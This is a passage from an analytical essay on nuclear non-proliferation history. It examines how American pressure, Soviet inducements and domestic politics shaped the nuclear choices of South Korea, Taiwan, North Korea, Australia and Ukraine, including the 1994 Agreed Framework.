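After South Korea joined the treaty, the United States wanted it not to buy the French plant, although the treaty allowed the purchase. France intended to put the plant under IAEA safeguards, so South Korea could buy it lawfully. As Burr points out, South Korea could have quietly prepared to build a bomb and left only the last steps, which would have meant renouncing the treaty.

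The United States had begun planning its response before South Korea ratified the treaty. An intelligence study of January 1975 concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles within ten years. In March the State Department told Sneider that it aimed to discourage the programme, chiefly by keeping sensitive technology out of the country, and listed ratification as one of several steps. Sneider wanted a "direct, early, and firm" approach. The department preferred to check its legal rights over American fuel and consult Canada and France before telling the Koreans what it thought of the plant.

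Surprisingly, France would not object if South Korea cancelled the deal, provided that someone compensated the company for its costs. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who represented France on the IAEA's board, told the Americans that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales".

In July, Lodal and Elliott (1975) of the National Security Council staff asked Kissinger, in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, to approve a direct request to South Korea about its reprocessing plant. They drafted instructions for the embassy to point out that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly the loan for Kori-2. They argued that a plant would convince the whole region that South Korea was building a bomb, and that North Korea would then press its own allies for the same technology.

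On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused to cancel the plant. He told Sneider that it was for "study and research purposes" and that Japan was doing the same without having joined the treaty. In October the Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter. The deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, reminded him that a year of uninterrupted running would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador admitted that this was "devastating" and said that South Korea might have to cancel if Washington insisted.

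The United States then made its threats more specific. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Kissinger ordered the embassy to take the demand to the prime minister and, if necessary, to Park. If the purchase went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2. It would not let South Korea reprocess American fuel, and future nuclear cooperation could suffer seriously.

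In another memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection, one American official argued to another that the United States should act because the plant could make it harder to sustain American support for defending South Korea. The memorandum does not show that anyone threatened Park with the loss of American troops. The documented threats were mostly about credit and fuel.

South Korea gave way slowly. In a 1976 cable, also from the National Security Archive, an official named Nam said that his government had come a long way and asked the Americans not to rush it. The science minister now accepted that reprocessing would be far too expensive, but the government wanted to know what the United States would do in return. The Americans replied that there would be no follow-up talks until South Korea had decided to cancel its reprocessing plans. In the eventual settlement, South Korea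 did get American cooperation in nuclear research.

The Nautilus Institute's summary of the CIA's 1978 report says that Park ended the French talks in January 1976 to avoid friction with the United States. Canada also had leverage, and had held up the CANDU agreement for most of 1975 because of the French plant, even though South Korea had ratified the treaty as Canada required. Canada signed on 26 January 1976, and the agreement required its consent for any reprocessing of fuel from Canadian-supplied reactors.

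*Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*, an article on the talks between the United States, France and Canada, objects that most histories treat this episode as a matter only between Seoul and Washington. The objection seems fair, because Park would have had a supplier if France had defended its contract. Kissinger was careful to keep French goodwill, stressing in *State Department telegram 299089*, held by the National Security Archive, that the United States was not trying to push French companies out of the rest of the Korean nuclear market.

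Park suspended the weapons programme itself in December 1976. The CIA's report attributes this to intense American pressure. O'Mahoney cites research that adds a second cause, the programme's limited technical progress. Without the French plant, the programme had no obvious way to get plutonium, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Taiwan joins the treaty and loses its seat

When Taiwan ratified the treaty in January 1970, its government, which called itself the Republic of China, still held China's seat at the United Nations. Jang dates the start of Taiwan's weapons programme, the Hsin Chu Project, to a few years after China's first nuclear test in 1964, so the project was probably under way when Taiwan ratified.

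Taiwan's reasons for ratifying are less clear than South Korea's. Nixon's order against pressing other governments was in force at the time, which makes open American pressure unlikely. Joining let the government in Taipei act as the government of China in a treaty that Beijing rejected. This may have mattered a good deal to Taipei because its claim to represent China was losing support, but that is an inference from Taiwan's position, and its leaders are not known to have said so.

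In October 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and the IAEA followed in December. Taiwan could no longer conclude an ordinary safeguards agreement with the agency. Inspections continued under an arrangement between Taiwan, the IAEA and the United States that covered the items listed in an inventory. This gave the United States a direct part in inspecting a country that most governments would soon stop recognising.

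Under this substitute, the United States had to negotiate for the full coverage that Article III would have required. In 1977 it demanded that Taiwan place all present and future nuclear facilities under their cooperation agreement. In late 1978, as the United States prepared to recognise Beijing, it was negotiating with Taiwan over a confidential assurance that Taiwan still considered itself bound by the NPT.

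### From the first warnings to the shutdown of 1977

The United States confronted Taiwan over reprocessing before India's test. Nixon's administration cared little about proliferation in general, but a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered its new relationship with Beijing. In November 1972, American intelligence concluded that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device but would probably stop short of doing so, since a test might provoke China and alienate the United States (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). Taiwan had bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model as India's, that could produce enough plutonium for two bombs a year.

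In October 1973, American officials learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. American experts visited in November and warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk. The foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, told them that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea, but one of the experts wrote afterwards that he could not guarantee this.

His doubts were reasonable. According to the Taipei Times (1999), Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974. It was also building a "hot laboratory", where scientists could handle highly radioactive material. A Taiwanese official said the laboratory could separate only about 15 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, Taiwan would have needed more than 400 years to separate enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb. The main worry was that the laboratory would teach Taiwan's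 scientists how to separate plutonium on a larger scale.

In the summer of 1976, American embassies again reported that Taiwan was trying to buy a reprocessing plant, and an IAEA inspection raised suspicions about work at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research. In September, the United States told Taiwan that no reprocessing could take place on the island. Taiwan replied that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, made the same promise to Ambassador Leonard Unger in person, and his cabinet made it public. In October, Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme.

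By January 1977 American officials had learned that the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. When another American team went to Taiwan and told the institute's leaders that Washington was becoming stricter about nuclear research, the leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes".

A few weeks later an inspector found an exit from the research reactor's fuel pond that the IAEA was not monitoring. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) describes the 1977 findings as attempts to use spent fuel outside the reactor site, in breach of safeguards. Burr's records give a more cautious account, in which the inspector had found signs of deception and a way to remove fuel secretly, but so far no missing material.

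On 26 March the State Department went well beyond seeking a promise about one plant. It told Unger to demand that Taiwan shut down the reactor, hand over its plutonium to the United States and end all work leading to material usable in weapons. It also wanted Taiwan to drop any activity that the United States, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive, although the treaty gives no member such a right over another.

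Chiang accepted in April. Within weeks Taiwan had stopped the reactor, closed the hot laboratory and ended the reprocessing deal. Only a few people at the institute knew the real reason for the shutdown, and the rest heard that it was routine maintenance.

### The 1978 pledge and the 1988 defection

By the summer of 1978 the Americans suspected a different institute, the military-linked Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology, of working secretly on uranium enrichment. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, who was now president. Unger had never seen him so annoyed. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and told Unger to take nuclear matters to the foreign ministry in future.

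A week later Chiang assured Vance that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production and did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. An American intelligence briefing from about that time found no evidence of a weapons programme, though some of the research still needed watching. So some of what alarmed Washington may have been scientific curiosity, or hedging by people who wanted to keep their skills.

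The CIA recruited agents inside the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research. In early January 1988 one of these agents, the institute's deputy director Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family while on holiday. American officials then visited the institute and found another shielded facility for handling radioactive material, which broke Taiwan's promises. The facility had not yet separated any plutonium. The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the research reactor, and that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, renounce nuclear weapons research in writing. By then Taiwan had been a party to the treaty for almost eighteen years.

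### What each stood to lose

South Korea had the most American troops to lose, about 43,000 after the 1971 withdrawal. It had counted on foreign credit for its next two reactors and on American enriched uranium for its first two. South Korea and Taiwan both bought most of their major weapons from the United States. But the American demands in surviving records focus on nuclear supplies, which Washington could withhold without weakening South Korea's defences against the North.

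Taiwan had no comparable garrison, but it depended on the United States for a defence treaty, diplomatic recognition, and the licences and fuel for its first power reactors. After 1971 it was isolated and had few other governments to turn to. South Korea, which had many more, would probably have resisted the inspections by American teams that Chiang accepted, and Taiwan's isolation helps to explain the difference.

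The threat to withdraw recognition was weak, however, because the United States was already preparing to do so. Unger pointed out in early 1977 that breaking relations would affect how secure Taiwan felt and therefore what it did about nuclear weapons. Washington could not honestly promise Taiwan the continued protection that Gerzhoy's theory requires. Taiwan still restrained itself, at least in part, which fits better with Lanoszka's emphasis on technological leverage.

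### Why the threats had to be repeated

The Carnegie Endowment (2007) describes American pressure on Taiwan in 1976–78 as an "incomplete success", even though the United States had approached Chiang himself. One reason is that each of Taiwan's promises mostly covered what the Americans had just found. Taiwan gave up a plan to buy a plant in 1973 and reprocessing in 1976. American demands in 1977 covered heavy water and the reactor, and by 1978 the United States suspected enrichment work at another institute. Scientists who had lost one line of work could start another, and the United States took a year or two to notice.

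Chiang may also have had less control than he claimed. American officials thought that some scientists and officers wanted to keep working on weapons whatever he promised, and in 1977 Unger suggested helping the "moderates" among the nuclear officials. Or Chiang may have known about the work and hoped the Americans would miss it. The records are consistent with both possibilities. In either case, a leader's promise was unreliable unless someone checked the laboratories.

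The fears that had started the programmes also returned. Jimmy Carter campaigned in 1976 on withdrawing American ground forces from South Korea, and in May 1977 he ordered the first brigade to leave. Park's government responded by expanding its civilian nuclear technology in ways that would also help it build a bomb. According to Lanoszka, a South Korean nuclear scientist proposed that year that the United States extend its "nuclear umbrella policy" for Japan to South Korea. The American ambassador was astonished, since South Korea already had that protection and American nuclear weapons were stationed there. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, but South Korea continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s.

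Taiwan's position changed in the same way. In January 1979, just after Washington had recognised Beijing, a senior Taiwanese official told a defence symposium that the country needed nuclear weapons and that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Many attendees disagreed, but some Taiwanese now felt less bound by a promise the United States had obtained while it was still Taiwan's formal ally.

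Miller draws a more favourable lesson from the same history, arguing that by stopping these two programmes the United States showed that it would punish proliferation, and so discouraged other countries from trying. Lanoszka doubts this because American officials acted quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, and other governments may not have noticed. He also thinks South Korea was an easy target because its programme was at such an early stage.

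Neither country built a bomb, which is the strongest evidence that the pressure worked. Having to repeat a threat doesn't always mean it failed, since a government that expects another inspection may do less in the meantime. But to maintain that result, the United States had to keep sending inspection teams, using spies and quarrelling with its allies, and it depended on suppliers such as Canada and France to take the same position.

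## North Korea: accession for Soviet reactors and the 1994 deal

The United States restrained South Korea and Taiwan mostly by threatening to cut off fuel and credit. North Korea's protector, the Soviet Union, instead offered a new benefit, agreeing in December 1985 to build nuclear power reactors for North Korea if it joined the treaty. North Korea acceded the same month. In 1994 the United States also offered reactors, to get North Korea to keep the promise it had made by joining.

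### What Moscow offered

North Korea had not wanted to join the treaty. In August 1983 Bulgaria, a Soviet ally, urged it to join. North Korean officials answered that they had no objective ground for doing so while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, a Hungarian diplomat in Pyongyang reported (Rátkai 1983).

North Korea wanted a nuclear power plant because it was short of energy, and it had repeatedly asked Moscow for one. Pyongyang also valued the plant for its prestige, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report, Embassy of Hungary in North Korea to the Hungarian Foreign Ministry* (1985), which states that the two governments had practically reached a preliminary agreement by March 1985.

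Sources differ on the size of the Soviet offer. Radchenko (2015), in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, describes four Chernobyl-type reactors, while Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010) mention two. The CIA's memorandum *North Korea-USSR*, from March 1986, mentions "at least one" plant. All three describe the offer as conditional on North Korea joining the treaty. The CIA judged that North Korea's energy needs had outweighed its wish to keep an unrestricted option to build nuclear weapons. It also noted that Pyongyang refused to publicly acknowledge joining, which makes it unlikely that North Korea joined for the sake of its reputation.

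This is the clearest case of inducement so far, because North Korea had no power reactor to lose. The only doubt is over timing, since if Moscow raised the treaty only after March 1985, Pyongyang may have felt much as South Korea did when Canada changed the terms of a nearly finished deal.

Joining also placed few constraints on North Korea at first. It was completing its own small reactor at Yongbyon, which ran on natural uranium and needed no foreign fuel. The treaty allowed the reactor but required inspections, which North Korea could delay.

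The evidence that Washington proposed trading Soviet reactors for North Korea's accession is thin, although histories often say that it asked Moscow to press for accession. The declassified American papers show a different request. In 1983 the United States sent a note objecting to nuclear aid that Moscow was about to give North Korea, and the Soviets withheld or changed the aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Curbing Spread of A-Arms*. A State Department paper of January 1985, published in *North Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Wampler 2003), sought Soviet help in denying North Korea sensitive materials. Selling it reactors in return for accession was nearly the opposite. CIA analysts also inferred from the timing that Moscow had made accession a condition of the sale, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had known of an American request. American concern probably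 did make Moscow more careful.

The plan for Soviet reactors never got beyond a survey to find a site. Russia suspended nuclear cooperation in April 1993, and its foreign ministry expected never to recover the $1.75 million it was owed for the survey.

### Inspectors arrive five years late

North Korea was required to conclude a safeguards agreement within eighteen months of joining the treaty. It missed that deadline, received another eighteen months, and missed the second deadline too. It argued that inspectors should also visit American bases in South Korea, where the United States kept nuclear weapons. Radchenko thinks this demand was not unreasonable, though nothing in the treaty made North Korea's safeguards obligation conditional on inspections of American bases.

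Meanwhile the Soviet Union had recognised South Korea. In September 1990 North Korea's foreign minister told his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, that Moscow had broken its commitments as an ally and that North Korea would therefore seek its own nuclear deterrent and leave the treaty. Lanoszka's theory predicts roughly this response when an ally fears abandonment, although his cases are American allies.

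A year later Georgii Kunadze, Russia's deputy foreign minister, warned the North Korean ambassador that further delay could affect the promised power plant, deliveries of MiG-29 fighters and eventually fuel supplies. The ambassador replied that his government would move towards signing if international pressure stopped.

North Korea signed the safeguards agreement on 30 January 1992. By then President George H. W. Bush had announced the withdrawal of American tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea, and Seoul had cancelled that year's Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise with American forces. Radchenko thinks these concessions did more to bring about the signing than the Russian threats. He may be right, but the threats and the concessions came within five months of each other, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

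North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and only about 90 grams of it. Inspectors soon found that the plutonium did not match the waste left from separating it. Their samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had more than it admitted. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected that North Korea had stored waste.

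North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993, with Team Spirit under way again, it gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, just before the period ended, after the United States gave it security assurances.

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* counts this as a success for the treaty, because inspections exposed the violation and gave other governments grounds to act. North Korea's government must have seen it differently, since it let inspectors in after years of pressure and within a year faced more pressure over what they had found. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of threats against nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, argues that governments resist even believable threats when they expect punishment whether or not they comply. One reason to expect it is that a concession can reveal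 something that invites new demands.

### The Agreed Framework

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, from the Yongbyon reactor. President Clinton was preparing international sanctions when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, offered Carter a nuclear freeze. *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the visit had let Kim take control of the agenda and gain time.

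The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its Yongbyon reactor, two larger ones under construction and a partly finished reprocessing plant, according to KEDO, the consortium the United States, South Korea and Japan set up to carry out the deal. In return it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons and need enriched fuel that North Korea would have to import.

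| Stage | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| First months | Freezes the plants under IAEA monitoring | Start oil deliveries, organise the reactor project and ease trade barriers |
| During construction | Keeps the freeze, stores the fuel rods without reprocessing them and talks to South Korea | Supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and open a liaison office |
| When much of the project is complete | Accepts full safeguards and accounts for its past plutonium | Deliver the key nuclear components |
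| Completion, planned for 2003 | Gives up the fuel rods and dismantles the frozen plants | Finish reactors with a total capacity of 2,000 megawatts |

The United States also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and both sides were to move towards full diplomatic relations.

The order of these steps benefited North Korea. The Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises the US Congress, noted that the agreement put off dismantlement, removal of the fuel rods and the special inspection for at least five years. North Korea already owed that inspection under the treaty, and the IAEA had demanded it in 1993. But North Korea had to stop work on its own reactors years before it received any replacement.

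American threats were also part of the exchange. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the deal reduced the risk of a preventive attack on Yongbyon. North Korea was therefore weighing the reactors and oil against sanctions and possibly air strikes, rather than against being left alone.

### Eight years of the freeze, and its end

North Korea maintained the plutonium freeze until the end of 2002. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and American specialists helped seal the fuel rods in canisters. The oil arrived, though often late. Reactor construction fell much further behind schedule, and KEDO did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, the year before the planned completion. Washington eased its economic embargo slightly in 1995 and more substantially in 2000. The liaison offices never opened, partly because Pyongyang lost interest in them.

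In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. By the American account they admitted it, though Pyongyang later denied this. KEDO stopped its oil shipments the next month. In December North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty at once. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, point out that North Korea gave no new three-month notice and so had to rely on its notice from 1993. Yet its 2003 letter gave new reasons for leaving, including its place in President George W. Bush's "axis of evil".

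North Korea told American officials in April 2003 that it had nuclear weapons and carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The device used plutonium, the material that the Agreed Framework had kept under seal.

By 2017 North Korea had tested six devices, and in 2023 it wrote its policy of building up nuclear forces into its constitution. Treaty members have never formally settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

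### The plutonium North Korea did not make

The freeze prevented far more plutonium production than North Korea had managed before it. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, said that the second reactor would be finished "in a few years" and could then yield material for 10 to 12 bombs a year, as quoted by PLRC, a Californian peace research group. If it had started in 1997 and run at only half that rate for five years, it would have made enough for 25 to 30 bombs. The small reactor, at roughly one bomb's worth a year, might have added eight. These figures exclude the third and largest reactor.

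Perry had a reason to stress the danger. North Korea might not have finished the second reactor on time, because its economy collapsed and famine struck in the mid-1990s. Without a deal, sanctions or an attack might also have stopped the work. But even a third of the estimate would have been a large arsenal for that period. Much of the deal's benefit lasted beyond 2002, because the two unfinished reactors had decayed during the freeze and North Korea never completed them.

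The freeze left North Korea with what it already had. By 2002, American intelligence agencies thought the country had probably made at least one weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The 8,000 fuel rods also stayed in the country. *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang* (Plunk, 1994) opened with a press report in which American officials conceded that North Korea could abandon the accord while it still had the fuel, and North Korea later did so.

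### Too small, undelivered or insincere?

The offer was generous on energy, since the replacement reactors would have generated nearly eight times the 255 megawatts expected from the three frozen ones. It seems less generous on security. The National Committee on North Korea's *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* describes North Korea as consistently demanding a peace treaty, normal relations and an end to American "hostile policy". The Agreed Framework included steps towards normal relations but no peace treaty, and it left the American alliance with South Korea in place. If Pyongyang wanted the bomb mainly for security, more oil would not have been enough.

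The failure to deliver what was promised explains more. The reactors were years late and the political steps were slow or missing, but North Korea still kept the freeze. It restarted Yongbyon only after the oil stopped, which suggests that the regular oil deliveries had kept the freeze in place. Stopping them punished North Korea for its enrichment programme but also ended the freeze on its plutonium programme, which was much closer to producing bombs.

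Those who think Pyongyang never meant to comply can point to its reluctance to join the treaty in 1985, the delayed inspections, the false declaration and the uranium enrichment. In the Carnegie Endowment's account, the deal gave North Korea time to develop missiles and enrich uranium at undeclared sites, while the regime came to use the threat of proliferation to extract aid it needed to survive. Radchenko disagrees about the early years. He thinks Kim Il Sung had not irreversibly decided to build a bomb, and that Russia lost its influence by using only threats. However, his documents are mostly Russian, so they are better evidence of Moscow's mistakes than of Kim's intentions.

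Knowing when North Korea began its enrichment programme would help to show whether it was reacting to broken American promises or acting in bad faith from the start. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the programme had begun about two years earlier, when the reactor delays were already obvious. That date fits both explanations. North Korea may have been insuring itself against American default, or it may have always planned to cheat and needed time to find a supplier.

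The most likely explanation is that North Korea was willing to halt plutonium production for as long as it was compensated, but not to depend on the deal for its security. A longer freeze was quite possible, though complete disarmament was probably never close.

### Why neither side could trust the exchange

Even if North Korea and the United States had both been sincere, they would have faced a commitment problem, in which each side would later have a reason to break a promise it had meant to keep. The United States could stop providing the promised benefits once North Korea had dismantled its plants, and North Korea could restart its program once it had received them.

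Suppose North Korea values the whole reward at 12 and its weapons programme at 9. An honest exchange leaves it with 12, a gain of 3. If it receives the reward first and keeps the programme, it has 21. If it disarms first and the United States withholds the reward, it has nothing. Dividing the deal into ten equal steps reduces these risks. In each step North Korea receives 1.2 and gives up 0.9, a gain of 0.3. By cheating on the first step it would keep 0.9 but lose the gains from the nine later steps, which total 2.7, so it does better to comply. When only two steps remain after the current one, it would lose just 0.6 by cheating, less than the 0.9 it would keep. If the United States foresees this, it will refuse to provide the last parts of the reward, which makes the earlier steps less attractive too.

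The Agreed Framework divided the exchange in this way, and oil suited this approach because the United States could send a little at a time. Other parts were harder to divide, since a half-built reactor generates no electricity and North Korea could not take back a full account of its past plutonium once inspectors had it. The agreement placed that account just before delivery of the key nuclear components, so each side would have had to take its largest risk at nearly the same moment, but they never reached that stage. Even after the last step, the United States could have withheld imported fuel for the new reactors, which reduced the risk to the United States but gave North Korea another reason to worry.

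The promises also had to outlast the people who made them. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and Clinton's successor was openly sceptical of it. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors. Pauly warns that a government facing several opponents may doubt that satisfying one will protect it from the others, and North Korea had good reason to doubt this.

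Another difficulty with rewarding a treaty member that has broken the rules is that other states might resist compliance in the hope of winning similar concessions, as Foreign Policy In Focus warns. North Korea had joined in return for a promise of reactors, and in 1994 it got a second such promise after refusing the inspections that membership required.

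## Australia and Ukraine: norms, identity and domestic politics

North Korea joined the treaty to get reactors and later froze its plutonium production in exchange for oil. The political scientists Etel Solingen, Jacques Hymans and Maria Rost Rublee put much less weight on offers and threats than on who governs a country and what its leaders believe. Australia, which ratified the treaty soon after a change of government, fits their theories well. Ukraine is harder to interpret, because it gave up inherited Soviet weapons amid American pressure, promises of payment and a long argument about what the treaty allowed.

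### Coalitions, identities and social pressure

In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen starts from how leaders stay in power. Leaders who rely on growth through foreign trade and investment have good reason to avoid a weapons programme that could drive both away. Inward-looking leaders, who rely on self-sufficiency, the military and nationalism, have less to lose from such a programme.

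South Korea under Park and Taiwan count against this theory, because both started bomb programmes while building economies that depended on exports. The theory better explains why those programmes ended, since both governments backed down when nuclear fuel or credit was at risk. An inward-looking government that gave up the bomb without changing its economic policy or coming under outside pressure would also count against the theory. A government that ratified the treaty early but kept a weapons programme would not, because *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation* (Solingen 1995) distinguishes ratifying the treaty from an effective commitment to it.

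In *Isotopes and Identity*, Hymans (2000) links a leader's nuclear choices to whether he sees another nation as a mortal enemy and whether he thinks his own nation can stand up to it. A leader who is fearful but lacks confidence in his country will look for a stronger protector. One who is both fearful and confident will want a bomb. A confident leader without the fear will reject the bomb, though he may still want advanced civilian nuclear technology and a prominent role in disarmament talks.

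Hymans's theory would be seriously weakened if a fearful and confident leader who was free to build a bomb chose not to, or if a leader without that fear chose to build one. A researcher can also easily make the theory circular by inferring a leader's identity from his nuclear policy and then using that identity to explain the policy. To avoid this, the researcher needs evidence of the leader's identity from subjects other than nuclear policy.

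In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee starts from the fact that only four states acquired nuclear weapons in roughly the first four decades of the treaty, and distinguishes three ways states come to forgo them. Under persuasion, leaders stop wanting the bomb. Under social conformity, they still want it but give it up to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Under identification, they copy a country they admire.

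Leaders who followed these different routes would respond differently to change. Persuaded leaders would keep their policy even if nobody else cared any more, conforming leaders would reconsider, and leaders who identify with another country would follow it if it changed course. Until something changes, the three routes are hard to tell apart. Sweden's disarmament campaign, for example, could reflect sincere belief or a wish for standing. Private records in which leaders discussed only fuel, loans and troops would be evidence against all three. Verdier has tested for peer pressure statistically across many states.

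### Gorton's reluctance and Whitlam's ratification

Robert Menzies, Australia's prime minister until 1966, let Britain test atomic weapons on Australian territory from 1952. In June 1961 Australia's military chiefs warned that China might explode a nuclear device by the end of the year. A week later the cabinet authorised Menzies to ask Britain to promise Australia nuclear weapons "if ever necessary" in return for Australia's support for a test ban. He wanted access to an ally's weapons in a crisis, and Hymans finds no evidence that he wanted an independent Australian bomb.

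John Gorton, who became prime minister in early 1968, wanted Australia to have a nuclear bomb. At a meeting of officials that March, James Plimsoll of the external affairs department argued for signing the treaty, both to restrain Indonesia and to keep close ties with the United States. Philip Baxter, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that Australia could build a credible deterrent. Officials later estimated that a reactor programme able to make plutonium for 30 bombs a year would cost 144 million Australian dollars and take at most seven to ten years. In 1969 Gorton proposed a 500-megawatt power reactor at Jervis Bay. Thirty years later he admitted that he had wanted it partly for its possible use in making a bomb.

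Gorton told the British high commissioner that signing a treaty he did not mean to ratify would be stupid, and that he expected London and Washington to "twist his arm off". But Nixon did not press him hard. William McMahon, a minister who favoured the treaty, privately asked the United States to intervene, much as a Japanese diplomat did a few years later, but Nixon declined. Gorton finally agreed to sign without ratifying, as a compromise within his government. Australia signed on 27 February 1970, days before the treaty entered into force.

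*From Ambivalence to Influence*, a study of Australia's part in the treaty negotiations, gives the United States a larger role. It argues that the American expectation that Australia would sign forced Canberra to work out a coherent nuclear policy, and that the resulting internal fight led the government to demand and win American concessions. This is compatible with Hymans's account of the signature, because the United States made Australia confront the question in 1968 but does not seem to have secured the 1970 signature with a threat.

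McMahon replaced Gorton in March 1971. He shelved the reactor because he thought it too expensive and inconsistent with Australia's signature of the treaty, so the signature already had some effect. But he didn't ratify either. In 1971 a Labor spokesman told an American diplomat that the party would join the treaty if elected. Labor won the election of December 1972, and Gough Whitlam's government ratified on 23 January 1973, cancelled the reactor and removed Baxter from its advisory committees. Canada had not yet made ratification a condition of nuclear trade, a step it took only after India's nuclear test in May 1974.

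Gorton and Whitlam governed under the same American alliance, so the alliance cannot explain why Gorton resisted the treaty and Whitlam ratified it. It may still have been necessary for ratification, since Whitlam kept the alliance and a Labor government without American protection might have been less willing to forgo nuclear weapons.

If anything, that protection looked weaker by 1973. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, lists Britain's military retreat from Asia and the American failure in Vietnam among the reasons Australians feared abandonment. If such fear alone made allies want a bomb, Australia should have been more interested in one in 1973 than in 1968.

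The threat had also receded, however. Nixon had visited China in 1972, and Australian defence assessments had become calmer before Labor took office, though conservative ministers resisted them. Whitlam's government may simply have accepted sooner than its predecessors that the threat had receded. Identity would then explain only why Labor was ready to accept this, a smaller claim than Hymans makes. His argument about Gorton is not circular, though, because some of his evidence for Gorton's identity is unrelated to nuclear weapons. For example, within a month of taking office, and without first consulting his cabinet, Gorton announced that Australia would send no more troops to Vietnam.

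The conservatives kept Whitlam's policy when they returned to power in 1975. Rublee could count this as persuasion, but a lasting drop in the threat from China explains it equally well. Leah (2010), in *Three visions of the bomb*, doubts that Australia ever had one national identity that changed all at once. Australia gave up the idea of its own bomb but kept its part in American nuclear defence. It has hosted facilities central to controlling the American nuclear arsenal since the 1960s, while also joining a nuclear-free zone.

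### Ukraine's inherited weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, 44 strategic bombers and about 2,600 shorter-range nuclear weapons. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, calls this the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. But Ukraine could not launch the missiles on its own. In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian missile-guidance firm told the country's Defence Council that even a button to block a launch would need Russian consent.

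Ukraine first promised to be non-nuclear in July 1990, while it was still a Soviet republic. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Leaders of the independence movement also reasoned that nuclear weapons would tie the country to Moscow's command system. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Ukraine tried to join the NPT in 1990, but Moscow prevented it.

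After independence, Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, became less willing to hand the weapons to Russia, which was disputing control of Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. The United States and its allies had told the new states that diplomatic recognition depended on a pledge to disarm and join the treaty. Ukraine never withdrew its pledge but now claimed to own the weapons. In September 1992 Yuri Kostenko, a minister and leading member of the Rada, listed conditions for ratification.

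| Kostenko's condition | What Ukraine had by December 1994 |
|---|---|
| Recognition that Ukraine owned the weapons | Membership as a non-nuclear-weapon state, with compensation for the material in the warheads |
| Firm American funding for disarmament | American aid under a programme that Congress created in 1991 |
| Return of the uranium and plutonium from the warheads | A Russian promise of reactor fuel made with low-enriched uranium |
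| Robust security guarantees from the nuclear powers | Assurances, with no commitment to defend Ukraine |

Ukraine received the fuel under the Trilateral Statement, which the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents issued in January 1994. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, describes the statement as linking American and Russian non-proliferation aims to Ukraine's economic and security concerns. On 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day.

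Whether the fuel was an inducement depends on the disputed ownership of the warheads, which sets the baseline for measuring Ukraine's gain. If the warheads were Russia's, the fuel was a reward for joining. If Ukraine was a rightful owner, it was selling its own property and gained less from the deal.

### The treaty's categories or the money?

Budjeryn argues that focusing too much on American and Russian pressure obscures the treaty's own role. The treaty had no category for a country that owned warheads but meant to give them up. In a 2015 article, Budjeryn described it as providing "the grammar of denuclearization". Ukrainian officials used the treaty's terms to claim ownership of the warheads, citing Article II to show that they had not sought control over them.

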